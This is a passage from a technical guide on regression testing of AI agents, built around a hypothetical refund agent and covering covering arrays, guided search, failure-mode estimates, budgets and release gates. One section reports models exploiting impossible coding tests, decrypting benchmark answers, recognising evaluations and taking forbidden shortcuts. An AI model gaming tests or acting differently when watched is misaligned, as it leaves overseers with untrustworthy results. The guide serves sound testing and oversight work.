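The other two changes worked as designed but had worse effects than expected. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits, but users preferred better results to shorter waits. The prompt instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed individual lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both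 Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic, the instruction hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. The company now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

### Nine tests for 81 combinations

Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impossible as the number of conditions grows. Combination testing instead uses a covering array, a set of tests that includes every combination of values for any two factors, or for any larger number the tester chooses. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which nine tests cover every valid pair of settings in a system with 34 valid configurations.

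For the refund agent, an engineer might choose four factors with three values each:

- Tool reply: the first payment request succeeds, its reply gets lost after the service pays, or the service rejects a badly formatted order number.
- Session history: the session is new, has resumed after an idle hour, or is so long that the harness has summarised its early messages.
- User behaviour: after the first payment request, the customer waits, repeats her request or changes the subject.
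- Permissions: the agent can pay alone, needs approval for each payment, or loses permission to pay after its first request.

These give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, but nine tests cover every pair of values.

| Test | Tool reply | Session history | User behaviour | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | New | Waits | Pays alone |
| 2 | Success | Resumed | Repeats request | Needs approval |
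| 3 | Success | Long | Changes subject | Loses permission |
| 4 | Lost | New | Repeats request | Loses permission |
| 5 | Lost | Resumed | Changes subject | Pays alone |
| 6 | Lost | Long | Waits | Needs approval |
| 7 | Rejected | New | Changes subject | Needs approval |
| 8 | Rejected | Resumed | Waits | Loses permission |
| 9 | Rejected | Long | Repeats request | Pays alone |

Any two factors have nine pairs of values, and there are six ways to choose two factors, which makes 54 pairs. Each test covers six of them, so the nine tests cover each pair exactly once. Fewer tests would not be enough, because two factors alone require nine.

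The engineer also has to decide what the agent should do in each test. In test 8, for example, the agent can no longer resend the request with a corrected order number, so it should hand over the case. The values can come from past incidents or from a language model. SafeAudit, a system built by Chen and colleagues, varied how users delegate, from making urgent requests to telling the agent not to ask before choosing.

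Running each test 29 times, as calculated earlier for a 10% failure rate, takes 261 runs for the nine tests and 2,349 for all 81 combinations.

When a test fails, the engineer can reset one factor at a time to its normal value and keep only the conditions needed to reproduce the failure, as when reducing a trace.

### What pair coverage misses

The nine tests can miss a failure that needs three conditions. Suppose the refund agent's harness has the Claude Code bug. In a resumed session, the reply to a payment request gets lost, and the agent decides to check the records before paying again. A step later, the harness discards that reasoning. The customer repeats her request and the agent pays a second time. None of the nine tests combines a lost reply, a resumed session and a repeated request. They cover only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three values, and covering them all takes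 27 tests.

A third condition can also hide a failure that needs only two conditions. Only test 4 combines a lost reply with a repeated request, but the agent has lost permission to pay by then, so even a blind retry can't produce a second payment. The refund oracle would still catch the attempt in the harness's log, but a check of payments alone would miss it. The engineer should add a tenth test with a lost reply, a repeated request and normal permissions.

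Covering arrays also don't account for the order of events. A Claude Code test with six turns, an idle hour and one more turn would have passed despite the bug, while a test with the idle hour before the six turns could have exposed it.

To find failures that depend on the order of events, engineers can use a sequence covering array, a set of tests in which any two events, or any three, occur in every possible order at least once. Four events have 24 possible orders, but two tests, one order and its reverse, are enough to put every event both before and after every other. Finding failures that need three events in a particular order takes more tests. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* used such arrays to reorder the options in multiple-choice questions for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is a much simpler problem than reordering the events in an agent's run.

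### How many conditions failures usually need

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) compares 329 error reports from a NASA data system with earlier studies of other software. None of the failures it reviews needed more than six conditions to trigger.

The share of failures that pair testing could find varied widely. It was 97% for 109 medical device recalls and more than 70% for early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. The medical figure excludes another 233 recalls whose records had too little detail, and complicated failures may be over-represented among them.

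The software most like an agent was NASA's Remote Agent, which planned a spacecraft's operations without human help. Pair testing found more than 80% of the flaws that kept Remote Agent from producing a correct plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

Qin and colleagues summarise this research as showing that tests covering all pairs of factors find over 70% of faults, and tests covering all three-way combinations find about 90%. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute where Kuhn worked, warns that pairs aren't enough and recommends covering combinations of four to six factors. This can require many more tests. For a system with 20 factors of ten values each, Kuhn and colleagues put the number at 180 for all pairs and about 20,000 for all combinations of four.

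Nobody appears to have made a similar count for language-model agents. The recent papers NIST (2024) lists for its project on AI systems deal with machine-learning data and autonomy. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on deep learning, describes the small number of conditions as an assumption behind the method.

Some agent failures depend on combinations of conditions. In Zhou and colleagues' message experiments, the fault's position and the agents' layout both mattered. But the older counts may not apply to agents. A language model processes its whole prompt at once, so any earlier message might affect a decision, and a condition may make a failure more likely without being necessary for it. Kuhn and colleagues also expected the method to work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, as agents do. Pair tests are a low-effort way to start testing an agent, but passing them is weak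 evidence that no combination will fail.

### Letting results guide the search

A guided search uses the results of each test to choose the next, whereas a covering array fixes all its tests in advance. Guided search is a form of fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of varied tests.

*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) compared guided search with combination tests on three question-answering applications, including BMW's in-car navigation assistant. STELLAR describes a user's message by features such as the type of restaurant, politeness, slang and misheard words. The navigation tests had 13 features, with more than 11 million possible combinations. STELLAR starts with 20 random combinations, has a language model write a message for each, and scores the application's replies. It then mixes and alters the combinations that led to the worst replies.

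In the same time, STELLAR found on average 2.5 times as many failures as the methods it was compared with. Tests that covered every combination of four features did about as well as random tests.

STELLAR's advantage was much less clear in the variety of failures found. This matters because a regression suite benefits more from new kinds of failure than from more examples of the same kind. With DeepSeek-V2-16B, one of the weaker models, random and four-way tests each found 89% of the kinds of unsafe reply, while STELLAR found 79%. With GPT-5-chat, STELLAR found 98% and the other two each found 96%. In the safety tests, the same judge model both guided the search and graded the results, so STELLAR may have favoured replies that this judge wrongly marks as unsafe.

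FLARE applies guided search to programs in which several agents work together:

1. A language model reads the program's source code and writes a specification, covering each agent's tasks and tools, the order in which agents should speak and how a run should end.
2. Another model call lists the behaviours and sequences of agents that the tests should reach.
3. FLARE runs the program on a generated task. It then changes one agent's model or temperature, or the agents' starting order. The task stays the same, because a new task would change what counts as correct.
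4. If a run reaches new behaviour, FLARE becomes more likely to reuse that test and that kind of change.
5. One model looks for differences between the logs and the specification, and another checks its findings.

FLARE found 61 failures in 16 open-source programs of 80 to 550 lines each. Five were crashes. (The paper's introduction counts these in addition to the 61, but its results include them.) In the other 56, agents did their task wrongly (25), misused or skipped a tool (16), failed to end the run properly (11) or spoke out of order (4). Many of these failures could occur without any interaction between agents. For example, an agent meant to analyse property listings in Rome used data for Milan.

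Hui and colleagues compared FLARE with three existing fuzzers, which found two to six crashes each. But those fuzzers could detect only crashes, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of FLARE's oracle than for that of its search. The amount of behaviour reached is a fairer measure of the search. FLARE covered 96.9% of the valid sequences of agents, compared with 87.4% for the best alternative, and about 91% of individual agents' behaviours, compared with 90%.

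The number of failures FLARE reports also depends on the model that judges them. It reported 56 failures besides crashes when it used GPT-4.1 and 67 when it used Gemini 3 Pro. Some failures may occur only with a model or temperature that the program's developers never use, so an engineer should reproduce each failure with the program's live settings before adding it to the regression suite.

### Building new tasks from a known failure

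*ProbeAgent* starts from past failures. A language model explains what the agent did wrong and under what condition. ProbeAgent then builds sibling tasks, which keep that condition but change the subject, data or output format. For example, if an agent analysed a spreadsheet but never saved the report, a sibling might ask it to query a database and save the result. A judge decides whether the same mistake recurs.

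Each new task has to pass three checks. In trial runs, a reference solution must succeed and doing nothing must fail. The checker's code must be open to inspection, and a separate model reviews the task for shortcuts and missing requirements. In 1,451 attempts to build a task, 349 candidates failed the trial runs and the reviewing model rejected another 638. The most common problem was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work.

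The project tested 22 combinations of model and harness, starting from 14 tasks in ten benchmarks, and collected 1,244 failures. It tested 119 explanations of failures on sibling tasks. Twenty-five of them had fewer than three siblings, too few for a verdict. For 20 of the other 94, the failure recurred in at least two-thirds of the siblings. For 26 it recurred in a smaller share, and for 48, about half, it never recurred. A team should therefore check that a failure extends beyond the recorded case before writing a broad regression test.

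The project's main baseline is a simple scheme that sorts failures into eight fixed categories. It put 264 of 961 failures under "incomplete work", while ProbeAgent divided those 264 among 163 more specific groups. Two people accepted 90% of the descriptions ProbeAgent assigned to a sample of failures, and rejected 83% of similar but wrong ones. These results support the accuracy of the descriptions, but they don't show whether ProbeAgent's search finds more failures than a simpler one would.

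### How likely the next failure is to be new

However a team searches, it will want to know how much it has missed. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Turing, gives the chance that the next failure belongs to a mode nobody has seen:

```
chance of a new mode = modes seen exactly once / failures sampled
                     = 14 / 200
                     = 7%
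```

This works because a failure whose mode appears only once among the 200 would have looked new to a team that had seen the other 199. There are 14 such failures.

The 7% is a share of failures, not of runs, so if 5% of runs fail, about 35 runs in 10,000 would show a new failure mode.

A sample of 200 failures gives only a rough estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an error limit that holds for any mix of failure modes. At 95% confidence, that limit is 36 percentage points for 200 failures. The error is usually smaller, but guaranteeing that it stays below five points would take about 10,000 failures.

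Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that the estimate is slightly too high on average, which is the safer error for a release decision, but can still be too low in a particular sample. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true value averaged 7.7%, but the estimate was below the true value in 43% of samples.

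The estimate assumes that the failures are independent draws from the same population as the next failure. Failures from a random sample of production runs nearly meet this assumption, but those from a bug tracker don't, because a tracker often keeps one entry for a problem that hundreds of users have had. This makes a common failure mode look rare.

Failures found by guided search aren't suitable for the estimate either, because each result changes what the search tries next, which biases the sample. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), which applied the estimate to software testing, found that this bias faded during long runs of one popular fuzzer. It rules out the estimate for tools that deliberately try something new in every test, which would also exclude covering arrays.

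The team also has to detect the failures and sort them consistently. A false success that nobody notices never enters the sample. The sorting rule can greatly change the estimate. In *ProbeAgent*'s experiments, one loose grouping put 961 failures into 23 modes, which would give an estimate of about 2% at most. A strict grouping produced 665 modes, 627 of them with only one failure, which would give more than 50%. A team should decide what counts as the same mode before counting, using a rule such as the three labels used in triage.

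Related formulas predict how many new failure modes a larger sample would reveal. According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), one of them works well up to a doubling of the sample but can become unstable beyond that. After 200 failures, a team could use it to predict how many new modes the next 200 would reveal, but could not rely on it for the next 2,000. None of these figures reflects severity, because a double payment and a clumsy sentence each count as one failure.

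*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which adapts the estimate to machine-learning systems in use, notes that few people have applied it to deployment risks. The estimate is harder to apply to agents because they keep changing. If a team had sampled 200 Claude Code failures before March 26, its estimate would have described the agent as it was then. It could not have predicted the idle-session bug, which didn't exist yet.

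Repairs also make an old sample misleading. Suppose 120 of the 200 failures came from modes that the team has since fixed, and each of those modes had appeared more than once. Those failures no longer help predict the next one. Removing them leaves 80 failures and the same 14 modes seen once, so the estimated chance that the next failure comes from an unseen mode rises from 7% (14/200) to 17.5% (14/80). This still assumes that the repairs changed nothing else, so the team should record the version behind every failure and start a new count after each change to the model, prompt, tools or harness.

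## Keeping the tests useful as models, prompts and tools change

Any change to the model, prompts, tools or harness is a reason to rerun the tests, but it can also make some of them check the wrong thing. A team has to decide which tests to run after each change and keep checking that the tests still work.

### Dividing the tests by cost and purpose

*The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building coding agents, gives costs for three levels of testing. Tests with simulated model replies run on every code change and finish within seconds. Tests with real models run daily, and on a proposed change when a developer asks for them; each run costs $0.50 to $3 and takes less than five minutes. Benchmark runs cost $100 to $1,000 and take hours, so developers run them only when needed.

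The refund agent's tests divide in much the same way. Replays and other tests with fixed model replies run on every code change. Live-model tests run before the release of a new model, prompt or tool. Most fault, combination and chaos tests are meant to find new failures, so they can run on a schedule without holding up a release. A few live-model tests also run every night to detect changes the model's provider hasn't announced.

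Harness changes need live tests too. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 35 releases of the coding agent Qwen Code on 50 software-repair tasks, twice each, with the same model. One release used 52% more tokens per task than the one before but solved no more tasks. In another release, the success rate fell from about 39% to 33% after a change to the code that translates the model's tool calls. Both releases passed the project's automatic checks. The project had more than 300 tests, but none ran the agent on representative tasks.

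The rise in token use is stronger evidence than the fall in success rate. Two runs of the same release disagreed on about 12% of tasks, so chance alone would usually produce a gap of no more than about seven points between two releases.

### A monthly budget

The prices and counts in this example are assumptions. The shop makes 400 code changes and 20 releases a month, and each live run costs $0.10. Five live tests check for serious failures such as double payments, and 35 check for less serious ones.

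| Tests | When they run | Live runs each time | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replays and fixed-reply tests | Every code change | 0 | Negligible |
| 5 serious failures, 59 runs each | Every release | 295 | $590 |
| 35 other failures, 10 runs each | Every release | 350 | $700 |
| All 40 live tests, once each | Every night | 40 | $120 |
| 30 fault tests, 10 runs each, and 10 combination tests, 29 runs each | Every week | 590 | $236 |
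| The late-payment chaos experiment | Every month | 800 | $80 |
| Total | | | $1,726 |

Repeating all 645 release runs on every code change would cost $25,800 a month. At one minute per run, each set of 645 would take almost 11 hours one after another, or about 13 minutes with 50 running at once, if the provider allows that many.

The cheaper options in the table detect less. Ten clean runs rule out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate of about 26% or more. If an unannounced model update makes the agent fail one test half the time, a single nightly run has a 50% chance of missing the problem, but five nightly runs have only a 3% chance of all missing it.

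A coding agent whose runs cost $2 each would need $34,520 a month for the same plan, so its team would have to choose among the less important tests. *CASPER* helps decide which to run first. It groups similar tests whose results tend to agree, runs a few from each group on the new version, and uses changes in the agent's logs to rank the groups by how likely they are to have regressed. This method found regressions sooner than a random order, though the evaluation covered only software repair.

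She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied a data-analysis agent at Meta whose 519-question benchmark takes about three hours. A fixed set of 200 questions, chosen to span the range of difficulty, estimated the full score to within 1.4 percentage points on average. Reusing old results for questions whose outcomes rarely changed gave a less accurate estimate than running a random selection of about the same size. She and Lin recommend choosing the set again after any material change and running the full benchmark from time to time.

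Their method estimates an average, and they did not test how many regressions it misses. If the double-refund test were among the 319 questions left out, the fault could return without changing the estimate. Every test for a serious failure should therefore run each time. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) likewise includes every safety test and every previously fixed failure in the sample that runs before a change is merged. It also warns against saving money by testing with a weaker model, because models differ in how well they follow the same instructions.

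*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a token limit for each run and an alert on daily spending. Runs that hit the limit should still appear in the results, as should runs that time out. In the Qwen Code study, unsolved tasks used 2.7 times as many tokens as solved ones.

### What blocks a release

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a release check with three results: promote the new version, hold it, or roll back to the old one. For the refund agent, the team could apply them like this:

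| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| A fixed-reply test fails | Block the code change |
| A live run commits one of the serious violations listed earlier | Block the release |
| A lesser test clearly misses its threshold | Block the release unless the test's owner accepts the loss in writing |
| A result is inconclusive | Order more runs or ask a reviewer |
| Success is unchanged but cost or time rises sharply | Ask a reviewer |
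| A nightly test fails with no release pending | Confirm it, then roll back or restrict the live agent |
| A scheduled search finds a new failure | Triage it, and restrict the live agent if the harm is serious |

An average score can't replace these separate decisions. Song gives an invented example in which a prompt edit raises a content moderator's overall score from 91% to 93.5%. But the edited agent publishes personal data in 3 of 20 cases that test for this, so the release check blocks the edit.

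Song's rule for safety tests requires no failures in three to five trials of each case. This is too lenient for payments, because an agent that pays twice in 5% of runs would still pass all five trials of a case 77% of the time.

Sometimes the team can't keep the old version because the provider is retiring its model. Song treats a forced model change as a release that needs the full set of tests. The team should run them well before the retirement date, so that it has time to repair the agent if the new model fails. If it can't repair the agent in time, it can send uncertain refunds to staff.

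### How a test goes bad

A test can keep passing long after it has stopped protecting anything, or start failing agents that do the job well.

| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A tool's contract changes | The stand-in accepts requests that the real service rejects | Compare the two regularly and update the stand-in |
| The fixture no longer resembles real use | The test passes while similar live requests fail | Rebuild the fixture from recent traces, keeping the original fault |
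| The oracle rejects a new correct method | Failures jump after a model upgrade, but the records are right | Correct the oracle and add the run to its own tests |
| The trigger stops firing | More runs end with no verdict | Attach the fault to the call that the agent now makes |
| Developers tune the agent to known cases | Known cases pass and held-back variants fail | Repair the general fault and write new variants |

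*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer services, notes that the interface an agent works through can change even when the model's name and the benchmark don't. It recommends replaying representative failures after updates to models, tools or knowledge.

Some mismatches come from the fixture's design. If a stand-in returns recorded replies in a fixed sequence, an agent that reads the policy before the order, instead of after it, gets the wrong reply to each request. Chronicle's check for changed call counts would miss this swap. Song avoids the mismatch by choosing each reply based on the request's contents and the current state of the simulated session.

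A fixture can also become outdated because users change how they work with the agent. Once customers learn that it handles simple refunds well, they may bring it harder ones, which old traces don't contain. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests testing any conclusion drawn from past records on later records that nobody used during development. The refund team could set aside the latest month's traces and check whether the suite covers the failures in them.

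The team checks whether a test can still fail by rerunning it on a version known to have the fault. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) does this for ordinary software, running each candidate test on the version that introduced a bug to confirm that it exposes the bug. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) checks a whole release gate by planting faulty prompts. On two sets of support tickets, one such prompt cut policy compliance by more than 90 percentage points, and the gate blocked it. A drop that large is easy to catch, so the result doesn't show that the gate would catch a small one.

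The original faulty agent may no longer exist if the provider has retired its model. For the refund test, an engineer can keep a short script that repeats the agent's mistake: it sends a payment request, waits for the timeout and sends another without checking whether the first succeeded. Running the script against the fixture needs no model calls, and it should fail the test every time. That failure shows that the stand-in and the oracle still work. A live agent might no longer reach the fault, however, so the team also has to track the share of runs with no verdict.

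Held-back variants reveal tuning only while they stay secret, so Song restricts access to them. When an engineer has to inspect one to debug a change, it moves to the ordinary suite and a new case replaces it. Even without seeing the variants, developers can tune an agent to a fixed set of them by trying many versions and keeping whichever scores best. The team should therefore use the variants only for release decisions and replace some of them regularly.

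### Agents that exploit or recognise tests

An agent can also pass a test without doing the intended work. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, so a model could pass only by exploiting the tests. GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, did so in 54% of one set of tasks. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (March 2026) reported cases of the model recognising a web-search benchmark and decrypting its answers.

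In these cases, the checks and answers should be where the agent can't reach them. The script in Anthropic's course deletes the test files from the agent's working copy before each run, then grades the result with copies of those files saved beforehand.

Models recognise tests more often than they exploit them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Their AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest. The study measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, so it doesn't show that they behave differently during one.

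*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that evidence is mixed on whether noticing a test changes how models behave. Some studies found that models refused more requests when they noticed a test, while another found little effect.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it a false one moved the results in opposite directions.

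A newer model may respond differently to being told that it is in a benchmark. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's share fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

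In an audit of a related model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company doesn't report how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

A test result may therefore be better or worse than the agent's behaviour with customers. The refund team can remove obvious clues, such as an order numbered TEST-001, and leave the purpose of the test out of the prompt. It can also compare test results with production logs. Suppose 1,250 payment requests time out each month, and the agent retries blindly after 25 of them (2%) but never does so in 59 test runs. If it behaved the same way in both settings, there would still be a 30% chance of seeing no blind retries in the test. With 125 blind retries in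 production (10%), that chance would be only 0.2%, and the team should look for differences between the test and real use. Possible explanations include the agent recognising the test and an outdated fixture.

### The objection that recorded failures give false confidence

tianpan.co's *Game Days for Agents* argues that regression tests for agents "rot into false confidence". An incident is one sample of what the agent might do, and given the same context again, it may act safely nine times out of ten. A test built from the trace fixes one path among thousands, and the next incident may follow a neighbouring path that no test covers. The article offers no data, but the objection plainly holds for a full replay, which can only repeat the recorded path.

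A live test fixes the starting point and the fault but leaves the agent's path open, so rules about outcomes apply even to paths nobody has seen. The refund oracle fails the agent for paying twice, whether it retried blindly or misread the records. Repeated runs also remove the need to list the paths. If 59 independent runs all pass, the total probability of failure from that starting point is unlikely to exceed 5%, however many failing paths there are.

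That protection has limits. Ruling out a path that fails once in 1,000 runs would take about 3,000 clean runs, or $300 at the assumed price. Variants add other starting points, such as a different payment tool or an impatient customer, but only those that somebody thought to include. More runs can't reveal a kind of harm that the oracle doesn't check for, or a difference between the stand-in and the real service. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* gives the sensible rule that a claim about an agent should not go beyond the most realistic setting in which someone has tested it. A pass against stand-ins therefore supports only claims about how the agent behaves with stand-ins, so Song confirms improvements seen in simulation by first releasing the new version to a small share of live traffic.

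The article recommends holding game days instead. One suggested drill quietly switches the agent to a weaker model to see whether anybody notices. Such drills can expose problems that regression tests of the agent would miss, such as an alarm that nobody receives or a stop button that leaves current runs going. A team needs both, because game days held a few times a year won't stop next week's prompt change from bringing back the double refund.

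### Ownership, version records and retirement

After trying several arrangements, Anthropic found that a dedicated team should own the shared test infrastructure, while product teams and subject experts contribute most of the tests and run them. In the shop, the engineers would maintain the stand-in refund service, and the finance department would decide when an agent may issue a refund. Each test also needs a named owner who responds when it fails.

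Song keeps a release manifest, a record of everything that goes live together, including the model, prompts, tool descriptions, policies and graders. If a release goes wrong, the team restores the whole set, because restoring an old prompt alone could pair it with a tool that it no longer describes correctly. A second record links each run to its release, inputs, tool replies and trace. For each test, the team should also note the original incident, the failure's mechanism, the fixture's date and when the known faulty version last failed the test.

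Song doesn't allow anyone to drop a failing test to get a release through. A test can be retired only after a review, and only if the policy or situation behind it has changed. When a test changes, both the old and new agents have to run the new version, because their earlier scores are no longer comparable.

This rule protects against deleting tests for convenience, but the suite keeps growing. At the prices assumed above, each new test of a serious failure adds $118 a month. Adding one such test a month for a year would raise the monthly bill by $1,416, or more than 80%.

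A review could therefore also retire a test if another test catches the same known faulty versions. If code outside the model now prevents the failure and has its own test that takes little compute, the live test can run once a month instead of at every release. A long record of passes isn't a good reason to do either, because a regression test is supposed to pass. The team should keep the fixture of every retired test in case the failure returns.

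### Measuring whether the suite works

A high pass rate may mean that the agent is good or that the tests are weak. Other measures are better for judging the suite, although each can mislead.

| Measure | What a poor result suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that repeat a mechanism already in the suite | The test is too narrow, broken or ignored | Loose grouping makes different failures look like repeats |
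| Share of failures first found by users | Tests and monitoring miss too much | It also falls when users stop complaining |
| Regressions caught before release, compared with after | Releases go out with faults that a test should catch | It looks better when developers introduce more faults that are easy to catch |
| Time from an incident to its permanent test | The fault can return before anything guards against it | Speed rewards hasty tests |
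| Releases blocked by a faulty test | Developers may start to ignore failures | Nobody can count these without reading the traces |

Anthropic's course recommends the third and fourth measures but gives no results for them. Song reports no measurements from teams that use the method, and She and Lin leave missed regressions and false alarms to future work. The figures given earlier for Wu's personal-assistant system come from a single case, so they don't show what another team should expect.

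A team can start measuring with its own incident list by recording, for each new incident, who noticed it first, whether a test for its mechanism already existed, and what result that test gave on the release that failed. If no test existed, the team needs better coverage. If a test existed and passed, an engineer has to repair it. If the test failed and the team shipped the release anyway, the team needs to review its release rules.
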